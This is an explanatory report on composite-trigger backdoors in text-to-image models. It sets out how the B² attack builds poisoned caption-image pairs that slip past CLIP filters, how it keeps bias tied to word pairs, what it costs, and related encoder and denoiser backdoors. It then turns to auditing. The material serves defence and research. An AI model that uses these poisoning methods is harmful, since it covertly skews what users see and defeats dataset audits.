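# Composite-trigger bias injection in text-to-image models: how hidden triggers steer demographic and stylistic outputs, and how to audit for them

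## Background: how text-to-image models fill in what a prompt leaves out

A text-to-image model is a program that generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. In composite-trigger bias injection, someone tampers with the model so that two ordinary words, harmless separately, change who or what appears in the picture when both occur in the same prompt. The picture still matches the prompt because the change only affects things the prompt left open, such as a person's skin colour or the wall behind them. Every model has to fill in such details, whether or not it has been tampered with, so an auditor who doesn't know how models normally do this is unlikely to notice when one does it differently.

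### From prompt to picture

Much of the research on this attack uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) summarizes how they work. A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into an embedding, an array of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The rest of the system receives only this embedding. The encoder in the early versions comes from CLIP, a pair of networks (one for images, one for text) that OpenAI trained together to match pictures with their captions.

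The picture starts as random noise. A second network, the denoiser, estimates the noise in the current array, removes some of it, and repeats this for a few dozen steps. It learned to do this from training pictures with noise mixed in. If z₀ is the clean picture and ε the noise, the mixture at step t is zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε, where αₜ and σₜ set the proportions. Training adjusts the network until it predicts ε well from zₜ, t and the caption's embedding. If ε̂ is the predicted noise, rearranging the equation gives the current estimate of the finished picture, (zₜ − σₜε̂)/αₜ, which is blurry in the early steps. To save computing, all this happens on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels. The starting noise depends on a number, the seed, so the same prompt with a new seed gives a different picture.

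Some features settle earlier than others. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to take the internal activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through a run and answer questions about the final picture. They tested it at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Answers about things the prompt had stated were roughly as good at step 6 as at step 21. For things the prompt hadn't stated, it depended on the feature: accuracy on layout, lighting and viewpoint gained little after step 6, while accuracy on clothing, hair, colour and texture rose substantially. In a picture of a doctor, then, the room and the light probably settle well before the colour of the coat. (Low accuracy at step 6 is weaker evidence than high accuracy, since the information might be there in a form that the language model couldn't extract.)

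The prompt influences the image at every generation step through cross-attention. Each position in the unfinished image produces a query vector, and each prompt token produces a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of a query and a key measures how relevant that token is to that position. The network rescales these scores so that each position's weights sum to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. In the notation of the survey *Generative Models* (2026), N image positions and M tokens give an N × M table of weights. Each column, laid out as an image, is one token's attention map.

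Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, worked out how to read such maps from Stable Diffusion, and Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, applied the method to prompts like "a red apple on a wooden table". Averaged over 16 seeds, the map for "apple" concentrates on the fruit, and the map for "table" spreads over the surface under it. The map for an adjective such as "red" tends to overlap with the map for its noun. Xiao and Legrady also warn against reading the maps as object outlines or as proof of cause. The second warning matters for auditors because a map for "doctor" that is strongest over a face doesn't establish that the word made the face old or young.

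Newer models have mostly replaced this design with a single joint attention over image and text tokens, but words can still be linked to image regions. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) recovers a text-to-image part from the joint attention of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and *RegionRoute* (2026) does much the same for FLUX.1 Kontext. *Seg4Diff* (2025) reports strong alignment between words and image regions in one layer of a model of this type. Tools built for the older design need to be adapted for the newer one.

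### What "a doctor reading" leaves open

The prompt "a doctor reading" specifies only a doctor and the act of reading. It leaves out the doctor's sex, age, skin colour, hair and clothes, what the doctor is reading, what the room looks like, and whether the picture should resemble a photograph. The model has to fill in nearly all of these details to produce a picture. It has learned a probability distribution over pictures given a prompt, and each seed draws one picture from that distribution, so most of what a viewer sees comes from the draw.

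The distribution is rarely even. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a doctor" consistently producing a man in a white coat, though the prompt mentions neither. Much of this seems to come from the training images. *DIMCIM* (2025) compared how often a model drew certain kinds of bowls and birds by default with how often they appeared in its training images, and found a high correlation, with some outliers.

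Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, studied how gender words affect parts of the image beyond the face. They ran captions through three older versions of Stable Diffusion, changing only whether each caption used "person", "woman" or "man", and sorted the objects in the pictures by whether the caption named them. Unnamed objects differed significantly with the gender word in every dataset, while named objects appeared at similar rates in most. On a scale from 0 (only with women) to 1 (only with men), unrequested children scored 0.27 in one of these comparisons and unrequested football players 0.72. The "person" pictures were also closer to the "man" pictures than to the "woman" pictures, and the same was true of the text embeddings, so part of the skew is present before denoising starts.

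Newer models still do this. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for scenes that evoke a known stereotype without stating the relevant attribute. Qwen-Image, a recent open model, drew the stereotype in 52% of the pictures and its opposite in 5%. The 52% is not a general rate, because the benchmark kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes where Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype. More surprisingly, naming an attribute in the prompt doesn't reliably override the default. In the scenes with the strongest lean, Qwen-Image followed 97% of explicit requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite.

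### Bias as a difference from a chosen baseline

Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, define bias as a subtraction. For a concept c in the prompt and an attribute a that the prompt doesn't request,

Bias(c, a) = P(a appears in the picture | c is in the prompt) − P_baseline(a | c).

An auditor can estimate the first term by generating many pictures and counting. The resulting share is the bias rate, which Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) use for both altered and unaltered models in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*. The second term is harder to define. Cai and colleagues variously call it the "desired", "ideal" and "expected" probability, but what someone wants from a model may differ from what they expect from it.

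The measured bias of a model depends on the baseline chosen. When Naseh and colleagues tested an unaltered Stable Diffusion 2, 18.2% of pictures showed a dark-skinned person if the prompt contained both "doctor" and "reading", compared with 7.3% if it contained neither word. If the baseline is the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, the bias is +10.9 percentage points. If the baseline is a target of half of all pictured doctors being dark-skinned, the bias is −31.8 points. If it is a trusted copy of the same model, called a reference model, the bias is zero by construction. The actual make-up of the medical profession could also be the baseline, but the country and year would have to be specified.

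None of these is the correct baseline in general. The reference model is the obvious baseline for deciding whether someone has changed a model, but comparing against it doesn't show whether the original was fair. A fairness audit needs a standard from outside the model, and choosing one is a value judgment that generating more images can't settle. Wu and colleagues make a related point about their own results. Their method finds disparities but doesn't determine whether they are harmful, and an association between women and dresses may be harmless while one between women and kitchens might not be.

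A higher rate when a prompt contains both words is not by itself evidence of tampering, because the rate can also rise with each added word in an unaltered model. In the same measurements, prompts with just one of the two words gave 13.2% on average, which falls between the rates for neither word and both. In a larger Stable Diffusion model, also unaltered, the share of pictures showing an old person rises from 12.2% with neither "Chinese" nor "eating" in the prompt to 27.6% with one of them and 43.9% with both. This pattern isn't even clear evidence that the words interact, because the one-word figure averages the prompts for each word, and the stronger word alone might account for most of the rise.

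### Matching the prompt, and counting what is in the picture

Developers routinely check text-image alignment, which is how well a picture matches its caption. They usually use CLIP, whose image and text encoders turn the picture and the caption into one vector each. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Computing it takes little compute and no human labels, but it only compares the picture with the caption. A young woman with a book and an old man with a chart can both match "a doctor reading" well, so a model that always drew one of them could score as well as a model that varied.

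A model can score well on prompt alignment and still add stereotyped features that the user didn't request. When Dai and colleagues ran their neutral prompts through four models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the best prompt match, at 99.6% of images, but also the highest average stereotype score.

To find those, someone has to look at the pictures and count. Researchers now mostly use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to do the looking. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to answer yes/no questions about each picture. For a prompt about a furry cat in an orange suitcase, the questions cover the cat, its fur, the suitcase, the colour and whether the cat is inside, and four yes answers out of five give a score of 80%. Another question is about the feature the attacker wanted.

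These counts are accurate enough to be useful, but they have limits. Naseh and colleagues compared the open model LLaVA's labels with people's on 500 images. For skin colour, people put the share at 89.0% and LLaVA at 87.4%, and they agreed on 97.6% of individual images. For an added object, both totals were 73.4%, yet they disagreed on almost one image in ten. The errors cancelled out in the totals, which may not happen with another model's images.

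The measured stereotype rate also depends heavily on the judge. On the same Qwen-Image pictures, Dai and colleagues got a rate of 52.5% with Qwen3-VL as the judge and 37.0% with GPT-5.4. The two judges gave opposite answers for only 0.8% of images, and the rates differed because GPT-5.4 answered "neither" far more often. The direction of a skew is therefore fairly robust to the choice of judge, but its size is not, so a comparison between two models is only meaningful if it uses the same judge and the same question for both. Some attributes are also barely visible in pictures. For nationality, disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status, the judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of neutral images, so a low stereotype rate for these attributes is not evidence that the model is unbiased.

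### Natural bias and backdoor bias

The biases described so far are natural biases, which a model picks up from unbalanced training data without anyone planting them. Cai and colleagues distinguish these from backdoor bias, which someone plants on purpose and ties to particular words in the prompt. A single picture doesn't show which kind of bias shaped it. If an attacker chooses an arbitrary feature, such as a top hat on Einstein, the pattern would look odd once somebody noticed it. But if the attacker strengthens a stereotype the model already has, the result would be much harder to tell from natural bias.

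Someone can plant a bias in an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. People often fine-tune models for legitimate reasons, such as teaching them a house style. A lighter variant, the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. If a layer's weights form a matrix W, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a 1,000 × 1,000 layer, a correction of rank 8 takes 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so people can share adapters as small separate files and load them on top of a model they already have.

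Small changes to a model can change features that the prompt doesn't specify. Yamamoto and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to push Stable Diffusion 3.5 towards chosen attributes. Averaged over eight attributes, they succeeded in 81% of cases under the loosest limit on how much the rest of the picture could change, and in 41% under the tightest. The same technique can also be used to reduce bias. Cai and colleagues describe a method that stacks LoRA modules to steer pictures towards a more balanced mix.

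### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Struppek and colleagues class backdoors as a form of data poisoning, a family of attacks that manipulate training data. Each doctored example is called a poisoned sample. In the textbook case, an image classifier's training set includes pictures with a small coloured patch in the corner, all carrying the same wrong label. The trained classifier gives that label whenever the patch appears and is accurate on normal pictures. The attacker preserves this accuracy so that the owner won't suspect anything. Attacks on image generators also began with single triggers, such as the Cyrillic letter that Struppek and colleagues used in place of a Latin "o".

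Lin, Zhou and colleagues point out that a backdoor in a classifier can only force one of a limited set of labels, whereas one in an image generator can swap an object, change the style or paste in a patch. Auditing also differs, because anyone who sees a classifier's input can check whether the label is wrong. When a backdoor in an image generator skews something the prompt didn't specify, each picture is an acceptable answer to its prompt, and the fault exists only in the proportions across many pictures.

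A composite trigger consists of two or more words that change the output only, or mainly, when they appear in the same prompt. Tests that vary one word at a time can therefore give nearly normal results. The bias rate often rises somewhat when only one of the words is present, an effect called leakage in this report.

### History: composite triggers before image models

The idea of a composite trigger came from work on classifiers. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) altered a face recogniser so that it identified a picture of person A and person B together as person C, but still identified each of them correctly when alone. They also altered a text classifier so that it labelled passages mixing sports and world news as business. On average over seven tasks, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time and reduced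 accuracy by half a percentage point. Neither of the two backdoor scanners they tried detected it. The scanners were designed to find triggers foreign to the model's normal inputs, but this trigger combined two familiar faces.

Researchers then applied composite triggers to language models. In *Turn the Combination Lock*, Qi, Yao and colleagues (2021) used a learned combination of word substitutions as the trigger, which is looser than a fixed pair of words, and reported success rates near 100%. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put one trigger word in the prompt's instruction and another in the text it applies to. They found that a model could wrongly learn to respond to one word alone, so they added training examples that paired an incomplete trigger with a normal answer. In a test on sorting messages by emotion, the full trigger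 then worked every time, and incomplete triggers activated the backdoor in about 2% of cases at most. Naseh and colleagues applied composite triggers to image generators, using them to skew features that the prompt didn't request.

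## How two ordinary words can be tied to a hidden bias

Naseh, Roh and colleagues first described the B² attack, short for "Backdooring Bias", in *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (June 2024). They presented the peer-reviewed version, *Backdooring Bias (B²) into Stable Diffusion Models*, at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. The experiments used hundreds of fine-tuned models, according to both abstracts, but the number of generated images is over a million in the first abstract and over 200,000 in the second. The detailed bias rates below come from the 2024 preprints, which agree to within rounding. Most of what researchers know about composite triggers in image models still comes from this one project.

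### How the training data creates the link

The attacker first chooses two words and a visual feature. One word is a noun, usually for a person ("doctor"), and the other is a verb or an adjective ("reading"). Because such words go together in ordinary sentences, a user can set off the backdoor without knowing that it exists. This would hardly ever happen if the trigger were a stray Cyrillic letter. The particular pairs in these experiments are rare, though. In about 7 million prompts typed into Midjourney, a commercial image generator, Naseh and colleagues found "doctor" 12,482 times and "reading" 18,614 times, but the two together only three times. None of their pairs occurred more than eight times.

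The attacker next makes the poisoned samples by having a commercial generator draw pictures from descriptions that contain both words and name the feature, such as a dark-skinned doctor who is reading. The attacker then deletes the feature from the caption and keeps the picture. The caption now mentions only a doctor reading, which is still an accurate description of the picture.

During fine-tuning, the image under the noise in these samples always shows dark skin. Since the captions don't mention it, the model can only improve its noise predictions by treating dark skin as the default for captions of this kind. Models learn ordinary defaults, such as white coats for doctors, in the same way. The training objective doesn't distinguish between defaults that reflect careless data collection and defaults that someone planted.

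If the training set contained only poisoned samples, every picture captioned with "doctor" or "reading" would show the feature, so either word alone would predict it as well as the pair does. Naseh and colleagues therefore added ordinary pictures whose captions contain just one of the words. Their standard set has 400 poisoned samples, 400 clean samples with only the first word and 400 with only the second. The feature appears in all 400 pictures captioned with both words, but in only about half of the 800 captioned with "doctor" (slightly more, since some of the clean pictures will show dark-skinned doctors anyway). To fit this data closely, a model has to learn that the combination matters. Huang and colleagues used a similar method for language models, pairing incomplete triggers with normal answers.

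Let a be the feature and w₁ and w₂ the two words. The attacker wants to raise P(a | w₁ and w₂) without changing P(a | w₁ without w₂) or P(a | w₂ without w₁). B² keeps those last two probabilities stable much better for some word pairs than for others.

### Why a caption filter lets the samples through

Earlier poisoning attacks often relied on captions that don't fit their pictures. To make a model draw a cat when asked for a dog, an attacker would supply pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Dataset builders can remove many such pairs automatically. LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned pictures, excludes pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.3.

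B² samples pass checks that compare captions with images because their captions are accurate. Naseh and colleagues use a function φ(x, y) that equals 1 if picture y accurately shows what text x asks for, and 0 if it doesn't. φ is 0 for a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog, but 1 for a B² sample, whose picture shows what x asks for and also has a property that x doesn't mention. Across thousands of their generated pairs, the average text-image similarity was about 0.33, and roughly 78% of the pairs scored above the threshold.

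It isn't entirely clear which captions these scores refer to, because the similarity check comes after the feature is deleted from the caption in the written description but before the deletion in the pseudocode. A filter would receive only the shortened captions, which could score a little differently. The difference is probably small, because the deletion removes only a word or two and the rest of the caption still matches the picture.

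Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Every caption leaves out most of what its picture shows, so a filter that rejected pictures for containing something extra would reject the whole dataset. In a poisoned dataset, one unmentioned feature appears with one word pair far too often, and a check that scores each sample separately can't detect that.

### Results with both words in the prompt

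Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Stable Diffusion 2 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL. The first version of their paper has results for five biases, and a later version adds a sixth, a yellow wall behind a president who is writing. For each bias, they assembled 300 test prompts containing both words. A third were short (up to 12 tokens), a third were medium and a third were long (more than 30 tokens). They generated 20 pictures per prompt with different seeds, or 6,000 per bias, and used LLaVA to judge whether each one showed the feature. They repeated this for prompts with only one of the words and with neither, and ran the original model on the same prompts for comparison.

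The table gives the bias rates in per cent, with the altered model first and the original second.

| Words and planted feature | Model | Both words | First word only | Second word only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" + "reading": dark-skinned doctor | SD 2 | 80.8 / 18.2 | 33.9 / 16.6 | 31.1 / 9.8 | 7.7 / 7.3 |
| "Einstein" + "writing": top hat | SD 2 | 47.4 / 6.9 | 13.4 / 7.8 | 6.4 / 5.4 | 4.5 / 3.5 |
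| "president" + "writing": yellow wall | SD 2 | 50.2 / 13.5 | 20.4 / 19.4 | 22.9 / 20.4 | 6.8 / 6.8 |
| "president" + "writing": bald, with a red tie | SD XL | 64.6 / 12.0 | 18.6 / 8.5 | 1.0 / 0.3 | 0 / 0 |
| "professor" + "cinematic": female professor | SD XL | 68.5 / 8.6 | 59.7 / 14.7 | 38.0 / 15.8 | 7.0 / 6.4 |
| "Chinese" + "eating": old person | SD XL | 68.8 / 43.9 | 42.6 / 32.1 | 29.8 / 23.1 | 14.1 / 12.2 |

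When the prompt contained both words, the rate rose in every case, by between 25 and 63 percentage points. The smallest rise was for old Chinese people, where the original model was already strongly biased in the same direction. An auditor who saw only the altered model's 68.8% could easily mistake it for a natural bias. A planted bias can also reverse a natural one. For professors, the original model drew a woman in 8.6% of pictures, and the altered model did so in 68.5%.

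In an easier test, Naseh and colleagues took one fixed prompt for each bias and generated 1,000 pictures from it with different seeds. On average, about 94% of the pictures showed the feature, and in some categories all of them did. Over the varied prompts in the table, the average for the six altered models is 63%. This figure is probably lower because the varied prompts contain many other words that affect the picture, and some describe settings unlike anything in the poisoned samples. The 94% indicates how strong the link can be for a favourable prompt, while the 63% is closer to what users would get. Comparing attack rates between papers therefore requires knowing which kind of prompt set each paper used.

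Even the 63% may be somewhat high. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4 write all the test prompts containing both words, because real ones were too scarce, and GPT-4 had also written the captions for the poisoned pictures. The test prompts therefore probably resemble those captions more than real users' prompts would. However, the researchers didn't try to push the rate to 100%. They argue that an attacker would stay well below that, since users would be more likely to notice a feature that appeared every time.

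Chance is unlikely to explain the main results. In the worst case, all 20 pictures for a prompt would agree on the feature, leaving only 300 independent observations. A measured rate of 20% would then have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300), or 2.3 percentage points. Rises of 25 points or more are far larger than that. Some of the differences in the single-word columns, such as 19.4% against 20.4% for "president" and the yellow wall, are smaller than the standard error and could easily be due to chance.

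LLaVA, the automated judge, was compared with human labels only on skin colour and top hats. Its totals there were within two points of the human totals, a difference much smaller than the effects in the table. Its judgments of age are more doubtful, because there's no clear point at which a person starts to look old. But LLaVA scored both models, so a constant tendency to answer "old" would raise both rates and shouldn't produce most of the gap between them.

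The attack hardly changed alignment scores. For prompts containing both "doctor" and "reading", Naseh and colleagues measured an average CLIP score of 20.14 with the altered model and 20.16 with the original. Across the five biases in their first version, the largest difference in any condition was 0.21, for prompts containing "cinematic" but not its paired word. The choice of prompts affected scores far more than the attack did. On the original model, prompts with neither trigger word averaged 22.1, while prompts with both averaged between 19.3 and 21.3, depending on the pair.

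A poisoned model can even score better on this measure. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) describes a simpler attack that ties a Nike logo to the single word "boy". The logo appeared in about 96% of test samples containing the word, and the model rose on a simulated leaderboard of CLIP scores. The poisoned pictures came from a strong commercial generator, so fine-tuning on them may have improved the model's ranking by also teaching it to follow prompts better.

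### Leakage from a single word

The clean samples with only one of the words are meant to keep the bias tied to the pair, but this only partly works. In the worst case, "professor" alone raised the share of women from 14.7% to 59.7%, compared with 68.5% for both words. "Cinematic" alone raised it from 15.8% to 38.0%.

To measure how much of each effect depends on the combination, we can subtract the sum of the rises each word causes alone from the rise when both are present. "Doctor" and "reading" cause separate rises of 17.3 and 21.3 points, which add up to 38.6, but the rise with both words is 62.6, so the remaining 24 points depend on the pair. For "Einstein" and "writing", the sum is 6.6 points and the actual rise is 40.5, so 33.9 points depend on the pair. For "professor" and "cinematic", the actual rise of 59.9 points is less than the sum of 67.2. A ceiling at 100% can't explain this,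 because adding 67.2 points to the original 8.6% would give only 75.8%.

Effects on percentages need not add up, so the exact remainders shouldn't carry much weight, but their order seems informative. The two president biases and the Einstein bias behave like true composite triggers. The professor bias behaves more like a one-word trigger on "professor" that "cinematic" strengthens slightly, and it's debatable whether it fits the definition. An auditor who compared "professor" pictures from the two models would notice a difference at once. With the yellow wall, testing either word alone would show almost no difference (20.4% against 19.4% for "president", and 22.9% against 20.4% for "writing").

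Naseh and colleagues acknowledge the professor result as a limitation but don't explain it. "Cinematic" may be a poor second word. It appeared in 14% of the Midjourney prompts, and because it describes a style, it gives little information about who is in the picture. A model may more easily learn to link the change to "professor". If so, the leakage would depend more on the words than on the method.

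The fine-tuning itself could also explain some of the increase. The table compares the altered models, which were trained further on Midjourney pictures, with the original model, which had no additional training. If Midjourney draws more female professors than Stable Diffusion XL does, then fine-tuning on clean Midjourney pictures of professors would also raise the share of women. A model trained only on the clean samples would settle this, but the table doesn't include one. The omission matters little for the large two-word effects, but it makes the smaller single-word increases hard to interpret.

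Leakage can also affect people outside the target group. In prompts for other kinds of readers, "reading" without "doctor" raised the rate of dark-skinned people from 9.8% to 31.1%. This is a larger side effect than Huang and colleagues saw in their emotion-sorting test, but the comparison is loose. A language model choosing one label either gives the attacker's label or doesn't, whereas a picture of a person always shows some skin colour, so a slight shift in the odds can change the count.

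### How much poison it takes

Naseh and colleagues tested how leakage depends on the training data by varying one type of sample at a time for the doctor and Einstein biases. Adding clean single-word samples significantly lowered the bias rate for single-word prompts. Increasing the number of poisoned samples (they tried six amounts from 50 to 1,600) raised the rate for prompts with both words and, more slowly, the rate for single-word prompts. Because the amount of leakage depends on the attacker's choices, an auditor can't rely on any minimum amount, and weak single-word effects are not evidence that the two-word effect is weak.

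The standard experiments put the poisoned samples in a small training set made for the purpose. An outsider who can only post pictures online and hope that a developer collects them has less control. Further experiments imitated this situation by mixing the same 400 poisoned samples into larger sets of 10,000 to 200,000 pictures before fine-tuning. The poisoned samples were 4% of the smallest set and 0.2% of the largest. Even at 0.2%, the bias rate stayed significantly above the clean model's for both biases tested. The bias weakened but survived later training on clean pictures.

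The 0.2% figure slightly understates the attacker's contribution because it excludes the 800 clean samples that each contain one trigger word. The method needs these too, and Naseh and colleagues assume that the attacker also releases them. The total is then 1,200 samples, or 0.6% of the largest set. Most are ordinary pictures with accurate captions, so someone who inspected them would have no reason to remove them.

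This test can't establish whether the attack would work on a model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of pictures, an experiment that Naseh and colleagues say was beyond an academic budget. Although 400 samples would be only one in a million of LAION-400M, the more relevant comparison may be with the captions that contain both trigger words. By their count, 791 captions in LAION-400M contain both "doctor" and "reading", and 20 of the pictures show a dark-skinned doctor. Adding 400 poisoned samples would raise that share from 2.5% to 35%. If the model learns its default for the pair mainly from captions that contain the pair, a few hundred samples could matter even in a huge dataset. This is a guess about how training works at scale, and the fine-tuning results only weakly support it. Still, people who curate datasets could measure how often a feature appears in pictures whose captions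 contain a given word pair, and look for pairs where the share has jumped.

The attack is cheap. Naseh and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 in the published abstract. In the first version of the paper, about 500 Midjourney requests at two to three cents each come to the same amount, and roughly 80% of them give usable pictures. Having GPT-4 write the descriptions adds $2.80, for a total of $12.80 to $17.80. Neither figure includes the computing time for fine-tuning. An attacker who only posts the samples online wouldn't pay for that, and for anyone else the cost would depend on the model's size.

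### Other word pairs and newer models

Cai and colleagues have come closest to an independent replication. To test their repair method, they made 17 biased models with the B² method, using the same mix of 400 poisoned and 800 clean samples. They generated the poisoned pictures with FLUX, a newer model, but again altered Stable Diffusion 2. Before any repair, the average bias rate was between 86% and 90%, depending on which of three vision-language models was used to measure it. The rate for red glasses was only 42% to 47%, while every other feature was above 80%.

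Most of Cai and colleagues' word pairs combine an occupation with an activity, as in B², but some combine an occupation with a demographic word. They tied a cowboy hat to "surgeon" and "female", and a sleeve tattoo to "barista" and "black". This attaches the planted feature to one group within an occupation, so black baristas get tattoos and, if the method works as intended, other baristas don't. The original experiments also used a demographic trigger word, "Chinese", but paired it with an activity.

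However, these results are weaker evidence about composite triggers than the high rates suggest. Cai and colleagues' table compares the altered models with repaired ones, but gives no rates for the original model or for single words. The original model might well have scored high on some pairs without any attack, such as those meant to put top hats on performing magicians and make working nurses female. The missing single-word rates are the more serious gap, because without them we can't tell whether a model learned the pair or just the occupation. The example prompts are also short and plain, such as "a doctor reading a book", so the fair comparison is probably with the 94% for fixed prompts rather than the 63% for varied ones.

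Both projects are also limited to two-word triggers, though nothing in the method obviously prevents longer ones. The features are easy to see, and a vision-language model can identify them with a yes/no question. That makes the experiments practical, but they provide little evidence about biases in, for example, how competent or friendly people look, where human judges might disagree too. Even for these visible features, Cai and colleagues report that OpenBias, a tool that proposes possible biases itself, had trouble detecting the B² attack reliably. A clustering test that Naseh and colleagues tried assumes that the defender already knows the trigger words.

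The most important limit for an audit today is the age of the models. Stable Diffusion 2 and XL date from 2022 and 2023, and both use the older cross-attention design. The nearest evidence for newer designs comes from different attacks. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) covers Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1 as well as an older model, and its attack similarly aims to shift pictures towards a visual attribute that the attacker selects. But the trigger is a single Cyrillic letter, and the attack changes the code of the text encoders, so the model doesn't learn a link between words from data. *Customization under Fire* (2026) reports very high success for poisoned LoRA adapters in 20 configurations, including one type of attack that places a brand in the picture. It shows that small add-on files can contain planted behaviour,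 but not that two ordinary words can together act as a trigger.

There is no obvious reason why B² would fail on the newer models, since they also learn from captioned pictures, as it requires. Yamamoto and colleagues have already used small adapters to steer features that the prompt leaves open in Stable Diffusion 3.5, although their changes didn't depend on a trigger. Leakage is harder to predict. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1 both add a second text encoder, T5, to the CLIP encoder of the older models. If T5 helps them represent how the words of a prompt relate to each other, they might learn "doctor and reading" as a combination more cleanly, and testing one word at a time would then reveal even less than it does on the older models.

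## Other places and forms of hidden steering

B² works through a model's training data, and two words in the prompt trigger it. Hidden steering can also be in other parts of an image generator and have many other triggers. The location determines what an auditor needs to inspect, which could be a training set, a weight file, the code around the model or a service that rewrites prompts, and the trigger determines which prompts to run.

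The success rates of these attacks aren't directly comparable, partly because the attacks change different parts of the picture. Some replace what the prompt asked for, such as by drawing a cat instead of a dog, while others, like B², change only what the prompt left open. A high success rate at replacing dogs with cats is weak evidence that the same method could shift the share of women among pictured professors.

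### Hidden characters in the text encoder and the denoiser

The Cyrillic-letter attack by Struppek and colleagues changes only the text encoder. They made two copies of Stable Diffusion's encoder and froze one as a reference. They trained the other to match the frozen copy's embeddings for ordinary prompts, but to give any prompt containing the trigger the embedding of a text the attacker had chosen. The denoiser then generates an image from the attacker's text as if the user had typed it. Adding one backdoor took less than two minutes.

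The attack has two versions. In one, the trigger overrides the whole prompt, so a request for boats on a lake produces a picture of the singer Rick Astley. The other keeps the prompt and adds an attribute, for example by turning the picture black and white. This second version is closer to a planted bias, and its trigger can be an ordinary word. In one demonstration, the altered encoder added attributes to the word "male" wherever it occurred. The evidence for this version is thinner, because Struppek and colleagues judged it by example pictures and by how close the embeddings came to the intended ones, which gives no bias rate to compare with B²'s. They note that it sometimes fails on subjects with a distinctive look, such as celebrities.

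Struppek and colleagues planted 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character, and the encoder's accuracy on a standard image-labelling test fell only slightly. So an auditor who finds one trigger can't assume it is the only one. Struppek and colleagues also put this encoder into an image search system, where the triggers brought up pictures close to the attacker's targets, so the damage can spread beyond image generation.

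The encoder is one of the easier parts to check. Developers usually take it from a public release and use it unchanged, so its weights should be identical to the published ones. If they aren't, the supplier should be able to explain why.

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, an attack that alters the denoiser and leaves the encoder unchanged. Its trigger was mostly a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen. Its three versions paste a patch into the corner of the picture, swap one object for another, or change the style.

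The style version is the clearest case of stylistic steering in this literature. It too uses a frozen copy of the model. For an ordinary training picture, the frozen copy predicts the noise given the caption plus a phrase such as "black and white photo". The altered copy learns to make the same prediction when the caption contains the trigger instead of the phrase:

ε̂_altered(zₜ, t, caption + trigger) ≈ ε̂_frozen(zₜ, t, caption + style phrase).

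On captions without the trigger, it learns to match the frozen copy's normal predictions. The training requires no black-and-white pictures, because the original model already encodes what they look like. The training pictures came from a general public dataset, so an auditor who inspected them would find nothing unusual. In B², by contrast, the planted feature is visible in the poisoned samples.

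Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each effect. When the prompt contained the trigger, the style version produced the intended style in 75.7% of pictures for black-and-white photos, 64.9% for oil paintings and 60.1% for watercolours. The object version turned dogs into cats in 65.8% of cases and motorbikes into bicycles in 73.0%. The patch was easier to plant and succeeded up to 98.8% of the time, apparently because models learn fixed pixels faster than changes in meaning. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed. The original model scored 12.97 on FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), and the style and object versions scored between 12.75 and 13.25.

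An audit that only counts features of people would miss a planted change of style, so auditors should also check lighting, colour and medium.

The object version responded to meaning as well as to exact words. When a prompt contained the trigger and "puppy", the model drew a kitten, even though "puppy" had not appeared in its backdoor training. An auditor who finds an effect for one word should therefore try related words before deciding how far the effect extends.

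BadT2I also provides an early example of leakage. In one experiment, Zhai and colleagues replaced the invisible character with the phrase "I love diffusion" and used the patch as the effect. At first, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words. They fixed this by training the model to produce normal pictures for incomplete triggers, much as B² later used clean single-word samples. They also trained the model to ignore the phrase anywhere except at the start of the prompt. Because a trigger can depend on position, a test that puts the right words in the wrong place may miss it.

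### Everyday words and biases that are always on

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used the everyday words "burger", "coffee" and "drink" to make models favour McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. They did this to test bias measures on models whose biases they already knew. They made two altered versions of each of four open models. The brand was meant to appear in the trigger-dependent version when the prompt contained the trigger word, while in the "extreme" version it could appear without one.

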